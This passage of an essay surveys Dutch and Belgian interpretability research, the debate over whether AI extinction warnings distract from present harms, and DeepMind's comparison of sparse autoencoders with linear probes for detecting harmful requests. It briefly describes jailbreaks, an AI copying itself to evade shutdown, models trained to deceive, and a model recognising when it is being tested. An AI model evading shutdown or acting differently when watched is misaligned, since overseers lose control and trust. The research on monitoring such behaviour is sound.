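Kapitan and Nuijten disagreed about whether companies should reveal how their models are built. Kapitan wanted them to, so that other scientists could check the models and "break open the black box". Nuijten thought OpenAI should keep GPT-4's design secret because publishing it might help many small groups build something lethal, as if nuclear weapons had become easy to make. University researchers who study the insides of models need access to them. If policymakers adopted Nuijten's view, the fear of catastrophe could give people a stronger reason to want interpretability research while making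 it harder to do outside the companies.

In Belgium, Vincent Ginis of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel sees national rivalry as a distraction from both present and future harms. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he complained in the newspaper *De Standaard* that governments had stopped discussing danger and talked only about who would own and control AI. The dangers he had in mind included mass unemployment, disinformation, and AI whose decisions people can no longer understand or control. He also blames scientists, because their disagreements let politicians pick whichever story suits them. A quarrel between Dobbe and Meindertsma over which risk matters more could have that effect.

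### The distraction argument step by step

The most careful examination of the objection comes largely from Belgium. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three arguments they had found mainly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert are philosophers at KU Leuven, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. The team therefore isn't neutral, but readers can check its reasoning for themselves.

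In their version, the distraction argument has two premises. According to the first, talk about existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their legislation on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk about existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

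They find the argument weakest where it claims causation. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings, since it attracted both investors and people worried about AI. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates about their own industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the risks. The governor of California signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

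The team concedes that some distraction is possible. Someone who worries about biased output may want developers to clean up the training data, while someone who fears an AI takeover may consider that a waste of effort. When the two concerns call for different work, time spent on one can't be spent on the other.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. One governor's decisions show only that this governor wasn't distracted. They explain the emphasis on extinction at Bletchley by saying that an international summit naturally deals with global problems, but that doesn't answer the complaint about who was invited. Dobbe also doesn't have to defend everything in their reconstruction of the argument. He can accept that ChatGPT caused the investment boom and still hold that companies find talk of superintelligence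 useful. Swoboda and colleagues reply that such talk would be a risky strategy, because frightened politicians may well regulate more. This prediction is plausible, but Sunak did the opposite.

The second argument is that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, and that because we have good reason to correct those failings anyway, we have little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter. The argument also becomes trivially true and gives no guidance if its defenders count every bad outcome as a human failing.

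Kapitan's remark about switching AI off is a version of the third argument. People would have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence could threaten anyone, because they would first have to build it, give it resources and perhaps weapons, and then fail to shut it down. Nuijten had already given the usual reply, that a clever enough system would know about the off switch and copy itself elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this makes the later chances unreliable. The best time to intervene is before anyone builds such a system, as the signatories of the pause letter asked.

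### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about extinction makes people care less about other harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

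Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. The fourth group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

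The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
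| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but they rose in five of the six results in the table. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

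The exception is the impact of immediate harm in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its results. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but any effect of this kind is probably small. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

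The Observatory has the only results that include Dutch readers. Alexia Georgiadis, who worked there, questioned 500 Dutch and American adults before and after showing them articles or videos about AI and extinction, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it for the first time, and this share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

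These figures show that the Observatory's method can change what people say, at least for a few minutes. The study had no control group, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A reader of the Observatory's summary also warned that people on Prolific, which supplied the participants, are more educated and more left-leaning than the general public. Hoes and Gilardi used Prolific too, but balanced their samples for gender and political views.

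Georgiadis didn't ask about bias, privacy or jobs as competing concerns, so her study can't be used to test the distraction claim. Her ranking question does illustrate how distraction could arise, because when AI moves up a list of possible causes of extinction, another cause, perhaps nuclear war or climate change, has to move down.

Public awareness has since grown, at least in the United States. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of respondents who name AI unprompted among three possible causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in late 2026. In surveys of 300 people, chance alone would rarely produce the latest rise. The Observatory calls its method rough and attaches little meaning to the 34% figure on its own. If warnings of extinction distract the public, the effect should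 now be easier to detect than when Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024.

### Attention is not the same as research money

Hoes and Gilardi's results could be entirely right about the public even if grants and students moved from one subject to the other. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a research council has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

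Whether funding one kind of research takes money from another depends on the funder. If a research council such as NWO gave part of a fixed budget to work on catastrophic risk, less would be left for other applicants. If a donor like Tallinn pays for that work with money he would otherwise have spent on preventing pandemics, researchers who study bias in AI lose no funding, though they may still lose students. Van Heezik cites reports that Open Philanthropy had set aside almost half a billion dollars to recruit talent for work on catastrophic risk, with fellowships of up to $80,000 a year. To show that this harmed other research, someone would have to find out what those students would otherwise have done.

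Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding. This rules out a collapse, but their funding might have been higher if donors had been less worried about extinction. It might also have been lower, since alarm about AI may bring in money for every kind of AI research.

The few known facts about Dutch interpretability research don't fit well with the claim that warnings of extinction distract from other harms. InDeep won its funding in a 2019 round, before the Observatory existed. OpenAI's Superalignment grant to Hanna shows that concern about future AI can even lead to funding for linguistics, but it doesn't show whether researchers change their questions when they have such a funder.

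The two agendas also overlap in content. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), written partly during an internship at the Observatory, describes how existing AI systems could increase other existential risks. On that view, people who work on today's systems may be reducing existential risk without aiming to.

### The open letters of 2025 and 2026

Dutch academics have since made two public appeals about AI policy, neither of which discusses extinction. On 12 December 2025, a coalition that included Dobbe published *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future* (2025), an open letter to the parties forming a new government. The letter cites the Dutch benefits scandal, in which automated processes helped to harm thousands of families, and chatbots linked to psychosis and deaths. It also objects to data centres' energy use, the low pay of workers who label data,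 and the country's dependence on foreign technology companies. It calls for critics to be included in discussions and for claims about AI to be checked scientifically before the government invests. Its references include Dobbe's article on safety washing and a paper urging researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI.

In a statement in late 2026, the coalition, which now calls itself the ZZD-coalitie, said the state secretary's vision for AI ignored public concern about very large data centres.

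The second appeal came from Marleen Huysman of VU Amsterdam and other AI experts in January 2026. More than fifty professors and experts asked for an independent AI Council to advise the government, according to VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026). They cite risks to Dutch society and effects on courts, healthcare and education. They also want the council to help companies innovate within the law, so their tone is friendlier to industry than the December letter's. Antske Fokkens, InDeep's principal investigator at VU Amsterdam, isn't among the seven signatories the university names from its own staff.

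The December letter has 700 verified signatures, a few of them anonymous. Two are from interpretability researchers in the groups described earlier: Iris Hendrickx of Radboud University, one of InDeep's nine principal investigators, and Ward Gauderis of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The names of Zuidema, Alishahi, Chrupała, Bisazza and the other InDeep leaders don't appear, and neither do those of Bereska, Lang or Bakker. Their absence is very weak evidence of their views, because people don't sign letters for many reasons, including never having seen them.

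The list also includes people from both sides of the 2023 petition. Verhoeven, three people from Waag and a designer from Bits of Freedom signed, as did Remmelt Ellen, a coordinator of AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start research on AI safety. Someone who works on AI safety could evidently support a letter about present harms, so what Hendrickx and Gauderis think about extinction can't be inferred from their signatures.

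## Whether a safety purpose changes the research

We can't tell how a researcher designs experiments from their signature on an open letter. If purpose changes interpretability research, people who fear a catastrophe should choose different problems, use different methods or demand different evidence than people who study language. Otherwise, the difference in purpose affects only how they introduce similar papers.

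Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that interpretability research on language models split along social lines more than technical ones. They found people using the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that identifies the causes, inside a network, of what it does
- any research that looks inside a network
- the work of one particular community of researchers
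- all interpretability research

A probe meets the second definition but not the first, because it shows only that information is present. Whether it meets the third depends on who wrote the paper.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020, when most interpretability research dealt with images, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. Language researchers, including Hupkes, were already probing the internals of networks. By the time Olah's colleagues at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, this research had its own literature and a workshop, BlackboxNLP.

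Many of the people who followed them came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, often because they believed language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help make AI more dangerous. Language researchers complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing methods such as probing.

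On this account, the fear of catastrophe changed who did the research and where they published it much more than how they did it. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the newcomers' goals and methods a direct continuation of the existing field. They still see language researchers as more drawn to linguistics and formal language theory, and safety-minded researchers as more drawn to how abilities emerge during training. Their evidence is a history of the field based on papers, guides and social media posts. They didn't count how often each community used each method.

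Saphra and Wiegreffe also assign researchers to a community by how they entered the field, which doesn't fit Amsterdam's researchers well. Hanna published at BlackboxNLP in 2021, before his first work on circuits, yet they cite his circuit research as part of the mechanistic community's output. His papers are a useful test of whether a safety purpose changes the research, because the questions and funders change while the researcher stays the same.

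### How GPT-2 judges "greater than"

Hanna did his first circuit study in a programme run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A model that understands the sentence should continue with 33 or a higher number. The researchers scored it as follows:

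score = total probability of end years after the start year − total probability of the rest

The score runs from −100% to 100%. Over 10,000 sentences, with 120 different nouns in place of "war", GPT-2 averaged 81.7%.

To find the parts responsible, they used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another without changing its other connections. They made a copy of each sentence with 01 as the start year, so that almost any end year would be acceptable. They then ran the model on the original sentence but let one connection carry the activations from the copy. If the model began to favour years that were too early, that connection had been carrying information about the start year.

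They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of seven attention heads and four multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are components that process the activations at each word position separately. The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11 then raise the probability of later years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mainly through those three.

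The researchers tested the whole circuit by feeding the "01" sentences to everything outside it. The score fell only to 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they fed the "01" sentences to the circuit alone, the score dropped to −36.6%. These results are good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task and that the model can't do the task without it.

How the MLPs make the comparison is less clear. No single neuron in the layer 10 MLP makes it, but the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons roughly do when their effects are added up. The model's representations of years also lie in numerical order, but this doesn't seem to explain the comparison, because performance barely changed when the researchers removed that structure.

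Hanna and colleagues then tried other sentences. The circuit also handled a price that "ranges from $1732 to $17", but it failed on sentences such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 still predicted a number above 32. The researchers concluded that the model does something between recalling memorised answers and understanding numbers.

The researchers asked how language models acquire mathematical abilities, a question a cognitive scientist could also have asked. Redwood, a safety organisation, supplied computing, travel money and, by the researchers' own account, many of the ideas and techniques. It therefore influenced the method much more visibly than the question.

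The interpretability company Goodfire later reused the task to check a newer tool, because so much was already known about the circuit. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, its researchers split the work of GPT-2's MLPs into 589,824 features and examined the most influential ones for a war that began in 1711. Some promoted large numbers, as expected. But one of the strongest promoted the same large numbers whatever the start year, so it would support 62 as the end year of a war that began in 1790. Goodfire counts the exercise as a successful replication with some differences. Those differences matter for any use of such tools, because they mean that two methods applied to the same small model gave partly different accounts of a very simple task.

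### A better way to find circuits

Path patching is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and larger models have many more. Edge attribution patching, an existing shortcut, estimates the effect of every connection at once:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) × slope of the loss at the original input

Here z is what the connection carries on the original input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and z′ is what it carries on an altered one, such as "The key on the cabinet". The loss rises as the model gets worse at the task. The slope measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the receiving component's input.

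The shortcut fails when the loss is flat at the original input but rises further away. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected this by averaging the slope over m steps between the two inputs:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) × (1/m) × Σ slope at [altered input + (k/m) × (original input − altered input)], for k = 1 to m

Suppose z is 2, z′ is 0, and the loss is zero when the connection carries 1 or more but rises by one for each unit below 1. Replacing 2 with 0 raises the loss by 1. At 2 the slope is zero, so the old method gives (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and misses the connection. With five steps, the new method measures the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × −0.4 = 0.8.

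The researchers compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, the old method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because the method missed an essential connection near the input. The new method didn't have this problem. Its circuits were also more faithful on two other tasks, by about 0.1 on "greater than" and by at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. On a task about who receives an object, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while testing each connection directly soon gave more than 0.8.

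The six tasks included one each on grammar, gender bias and arithmetic, three lines of research in Amsterdam. The researchers could use the same method on all six because it needs only pairs of inputs and a score. They say they insist on faithfulness because studying an unfaithful circuit could lead to misleading conclusions, which would worry a linguist as much as someone looking for deception. An OpenAI Superalignment fellowship and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy partly funded the work.

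*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a mechanistic interpretability benchmark that Hanna co-authored, later included the method in a larger comparison. One half of the benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits on four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, the team finds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1 on average. A perfect method would score 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

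Mueller and colleagues report that the Amsterdam method does best on average. Its lead over the older shortcut on this measure is small. A simple average of their published scores gives 0.068 for the Amsterdam method and 0.075 for the shortcut, where lower is better. The whole lead comes from one combination of task and model, where the scores were 0.02 and 0.15. On the hardest science questions, the shortcut did slightly better. The Amsterdam method is therefore an improvement in some cases, but the benchmark results don't support using it everywhere.

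The other half of the benchmark ranks methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept. On this test, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons. Safety-minded researchers had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, so a shared test was useful to them regardless of why it was built. In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a language researchers' workshop, built a competition on the benchmark, comparing methods for a problem that the safety-minded community had made popular. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods was particularly effective for finding circuits.

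### One library with two justifications

Hanna next collaborated with Anthropic. As Anthropic Fellows, he and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer, an open-source library, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of the company as mentors. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present the library as a way to find, display and test circuits made of features, which previously required several separate tools.

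The library uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP does to its input. For a given sentence, the library replaces the MLPs with transcoders, adds a correction for their errors, and holds the attention pattern fixed. It can then calculate the direct effect of one feature on another by multiplication, and map which features led to the next word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna's later study of whether models plan ahead, tracing took from a few seconds in a small model to a minute or two in one with 14 billion parameters.

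Anthropic and Hanna justify this software differently. In its announcement, Anthropic cites an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the urgency of interpretability, and warns that understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. In his 2025 fellowship proposal, Hanna names developers, users and language scientists as the beneficiaries. He wants researchers with modest computers to find such circuits in minutes, and people without technical knowledge to get explanations through a website.

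This is the best evidence that the framings can differ only in the introduction, because the code is the same. But it is one case, and a library is designed to be general. The purpose may matter more when people choose what to trace with the library. Others now use it for their own projects, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes it as the open-source reference implementation for this kind of map.

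Hanna also explains in his proposal why the usual test of success doesn't carry over to circuits of features. A small circuit may influence the model's answer and still fail to reproduce it once everything else is switched off, as happened with the 65 features in his garden path study. He therefore planned a new benchmark with toy models whose circuits are known, measurements of what happens when each feature is removed, and attempts to steer real models by changing features. Anyone who wanted to rely on such circuits for safety would need these checks too.

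### Reading a network from its weights

The Belgian researchers were concerned instead that sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which learn from the activations that a chosen set of texts produces, may work poorly on other inputs. Pearce and colleagues, including Dooms and Oramas in Antwerp, wanted to read the computation directly from a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

In an ordinary network, each MLP contains a function that bends its inputs, for example by turning negative numbers into zero. This makes it hard to trace from the weights how inputs combine. A bilinear layer leaves the function out. It multiplies the input x by two tables of weights, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry:

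g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The weights for one output form a square table, and researchers can split that table into eigenvectors, which are directions in the input that don't interact with one another. If vᵢ is such a direction and λᵢ its weight, or eigenvalue, then

output = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

A case with two inputs shows how this works. Let x₁ be the strength of a negation such as "not", and x₂ the model's leaning towards negative words such as "bad". If the relevant row of W is (1, 0) and that of V is (0, 1), the output is x₁ × x₂. The table of weights has a single 1, for the pair x₁ and x₂. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, it can be shared out as two halves:

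| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

The eigenvectors of this table are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The formula becomes

output = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

When only the negation is present, say x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the two terms are both 1 and cancel. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the terms are 6.25 and 0.25, and the output is 6. The layer responds only when both inputs are present, which anyone can work out from the weights without running the network.

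Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this one in a small language model trained on children's stories. After a negation, it turns a leaning towards "bad" into a leaning towards "good". Its two main eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predicted the output feature with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers say they picked this example because it was clear. But in larger models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most of the features they examined, counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

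The most practical result came from a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its eigenvectors showed that a carelessly trained version relied on stray pixels at the edge of the image. Using only the weights, the researchers designed a pattern of such pixels that made the network misread digits. Testing on normal images might never have revealed this weakness.

An inspector worried about rare and dangerous behaviour would want this ability. The paper makes this connection in one sentence of its discussion, which suggests that researchers might prove limits on what a layer can output and so offer "better safety guarantees". The project also has roots in the safety community. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, started from Sharkey's proposal. The work began at AI Safety Camp, and two of the authors had support from MATS, a training programme for AI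 safety researchers.

A safety researcher proposed the architecture, but the Belgians took it up for broader reasons that don't depend on a fear of catastrophe. Dooms writes that understanding models will help make them trustworthy and useful. Gauderis wants AI systems that people can "understand and trust", and is also interested in how machines might reason and create as people do.

The method works only on networks with bilinear layers. These perform almost as well as the usual layers, but a company would have to build its model with them or convert an existing one through further training. In deep networks, the researchers also still need sparse autoencoders to identify which outputs to explain, which makes the analysis depend on a chosen set of texts again.

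### Explanations that add up

Gauderis and Dooms have since tried to define what makes a good explanation of a network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's syntax (its parts and how they connect) from its semantics (what those parts compute). In their example, a network identifies an animal and its colour. If its wiring mixes the two jobs, the existing parts will be hard to label, but researchers may be able to redraw the network as two separate mechanisms that give the same answers.

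An explanation in this framework must pass a consistency test. A researcher can label a part by its position in the structure or by what it does, and the two labels must agree. For example, a part labelled "colour detector" because of its position must detect colours. The explanations of the parts must also combine into an explanation of the whole.

Many explanations could pass, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest one that is faithful enough. They estimate its length in bits:

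length of explanation ≤ cost of describing the parts and wiring + cost of interpreting the parts

Redrawing a network helps only if it shortens the description by more bits than it adds to interpreting the parts. Suppose the description shrinks from 100 bits to 70. If the new parts take 20 more bits to interpret, the researcher saves 10 bits overall. If they take 40 more, the explanation is worse than before. The length of the description can be calculated, but the difficulty of interpreting the parts depends on who has to understand them.

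The team therefore relies on the hope, shared by many interpretability researchers, that the patterns a capable model uses are mostly ones people can understand. If so, simpler descriptions will usually be easier to interpret. The mathematics doesn't assume this, but the method is much less useful if it isn't true. The paper presents a framework with proofs and has no experiment in which people understood a model better.

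The paper says little about safety. Its introduction gives scientific insight and greater control over models as reasons for the work. The impact statement says that none of the possible consequences for society needs highlighting. Machine learning conferences suggest wording like this, so it shows almost nothing about the authors' views. One author, Kola Ayonrinde, works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while Flemish research programmes funded the work.

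Under the framework, researchers must decide how to measure an explanation's error, on which inputs, and how much error to accept, and a safety purpose ought to affect these decisions. An explanation might describe a model perfectly except on the one input in a million where the model behaves dangerously. If a complete miss counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.000001, which almost any tolerance would allow. A linguist could reasonably accept this explanation, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would have to measure the worst case or search specifically for inputs like that one. Gauderis and colleagues allow for either choice, since they say an explanation's quality depends on the interpreter's goals.

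Their more recent experiments continue the technical programme. According to their joint website, CompInterp, they have developed a bilinear sparse autoencoder that finds concepts spread over several dimensions, and tried it on Qwen 3.5, a recent open language model.

### Tasks, models, tests and venues

The table compares five studies by the reasons their authors or employers have given for doing them. The framings are approximate, especially for the two in the middle.

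| Study | Stated reason | Task | Model | Test of success | Published at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path study (Hanna and Mueller) | Linguistic | Sentences with two readings | Pythia and Gemma 2, up to about 2 billion parameters | Changing features changes the preferred reading | NAACL, a language technology conference |
| "Greater than" | Understanding a model's mathematical ability | Completing a span of years | GPT-2 small | The circuit alone keeps most of the score | NeurIPS, a machine learning conference |
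| Bilinear layers | Understanding models, with a remark on safety | Digits, clothing, negation | Small models trained for the purpose | A few eigenvectors reproduce the output | ICLR, a machine learning conference |
| Gender bias study (Chintam and colleagues) | Present harms | Choosing "he" or "she" | GPT-2 small | Fewer stereotypes, little damage to other abilities | BlackboxNLP |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing | Safety of advanced AI | Simple behaviours, then those of a commercial model | An 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing features has the predicted effect | The company's own website |

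Purpose has had little effect on which tasks researchers in Amsterdam chose, and they used nearly the same methods to study pronouns, verbs and dates. None of these university studies looked for deception, the central problem in the catastrophic-risk argument. But Redwood's programme also produced a study of dates, so researchers with a safety purpose don't always choose a task that resembles the danger.

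The choice of model depends more on access. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could develop their methods on a small model and then apply them to Claude because they work for the company that makes it. University researchers have to use models whose weights are public. A linguist can often use a small model, but someone who fears the most capable systems eventually has to examine those systems. Purpose and access therefore favor the same models, which makes their effects hard to separate.

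The divide in where researchers publish has narrowed since the safety-minded community relied on forums. But Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that the mechanistic community still preferred machine learning conferences to language technology conferences. Hanna has published at both, and the circuit-tracer paper, written with three co-authors from Anthropic, appeared at BlackboxNLP.

Studies with different purposes differ most in how they test success. Researchers concerned with present harms measured whether the network's output became less stereotyped or, in Sarti's case, whether translators caught more errors. The "greater than" study aimed to learn how GPT-2 usually does the task, so a circuit that kept 89% of the score was enough. In a safety inspection, the remaining 11% could matter most. A test strict enough for that purpose would have to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Pearce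 and colleagues came closest when they suggested that limits on a layer's output could be proved, but they have not shown that this works for a whole model.

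## Whether interpretability has made AI systems safer

Hupkes and Jumelet studied grammar for its own sake, and Sarti worked to help translators. They lost nothing by these choices if interpretability can't protect people from dangerous AI. But if it can, researchers who aren't motivated by catastrophic risk may be overlooking the most valuable use of their skills. The best evidence on whether it can comes from AI companies, in some cases from people who trained in Amsterdam.

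A claim about safety needs a stricter test than Orgad and colleagues' standard of actionability, because developers could often find the same problems without interpretability, by reading the model's output. Interpretability has made a system safer only if it helped prevent harm that other methods would have missed or caught only with much more effort.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

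In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, which their team and much of the field had worked hard on. Tom Lieberum, who studied in Amsterdam, was one of the eight authors. Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so the team couldn't check directly whether its autoencoders had found them. Instead, it tested the autoencoders on a practical task. The researchers reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help detect deception, they should already make something possible that was hard without them.

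The probes had to detect from the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, whether a user wanted help with something harmful. To make this difficult, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, to some harmful requests. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the training set didn't include.

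They compared two kinds of probe:

linear probe: score = w · x + b

sparse probe: score = v · zₖ + c

Here x is the full activation in one of the model's layers, and zₖ is k entries selected from the sparse autoencoder's list z. Training sets the other numbers. The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts because, with only a few meaningful features, it would be less likely to fit coincidences in the training data.

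The linear probe did better. On the unfamiliar prompts it scored above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it almost always ranked a harmful request above a harmless one. A probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

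Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activation x̂ instead of the original x, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also considered that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done poorly. They could not distinguish between these explanations from their results.

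The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the team noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. Removing such flaws improved the data for both kinds of probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor data. The two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat sparse ones at detecting deceptive behaviour.

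The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. It suspected that the field had put too much effort into the autoencoders, but still expected them to help people explore unexplained failures.

These results count against one method, but linear probes also read a model's internals, and they are the same kind of tool as the diagnostic classifiers of Zuidema and his students. Smith and colleagues think developers could already use linear probes to monitor advanced models cheaply for unsafe behaviour. Amsterdam's linguists therefore helped develop a method that is useful for safety, although they did not have that use in mind and other people had to collect the jailbreaks.

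Harmful requests are visible in the text, however, so a second language model reading the conversation could probably spot most of them too. For this task, the probe's main advantage is that it costs less to run. Detecting deception is a harder test because the text may contain no evidence of it.

### Nanda's more modest aims

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, helped found mechanistic interpretability and once hoped to understand networks completely. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin writes that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of that hope probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had shifted from reverse-engineering networks to working on problems where it could measure progress.

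Nanda's example of the new approach is an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell it was being tested. According to Nanda, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Steering means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. If researchers can weaken the model's representation of "this is a test", they can see what it does when it treats the situation as real.

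Some people think the change of aim is a mistake. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the DeepMind post argues that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that researchers who have to beat simpler methods on some measure will keep whichever method scores best, even if it explains nothing.

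Hanna's "greater than" study partly supports these critics. It would not have outperformed any other method on a practical task in 2023, but Goodfire later used its circuit to check a newer tool. However, without the kind of comparison the critics dislike, the DeepMind team might have spent several more years improving autoencoders that performed worse than a linear probe. The objection is a good reason to fund some research without a practical target, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular method is ready for use in safety.

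### Circuit tracing in Claude

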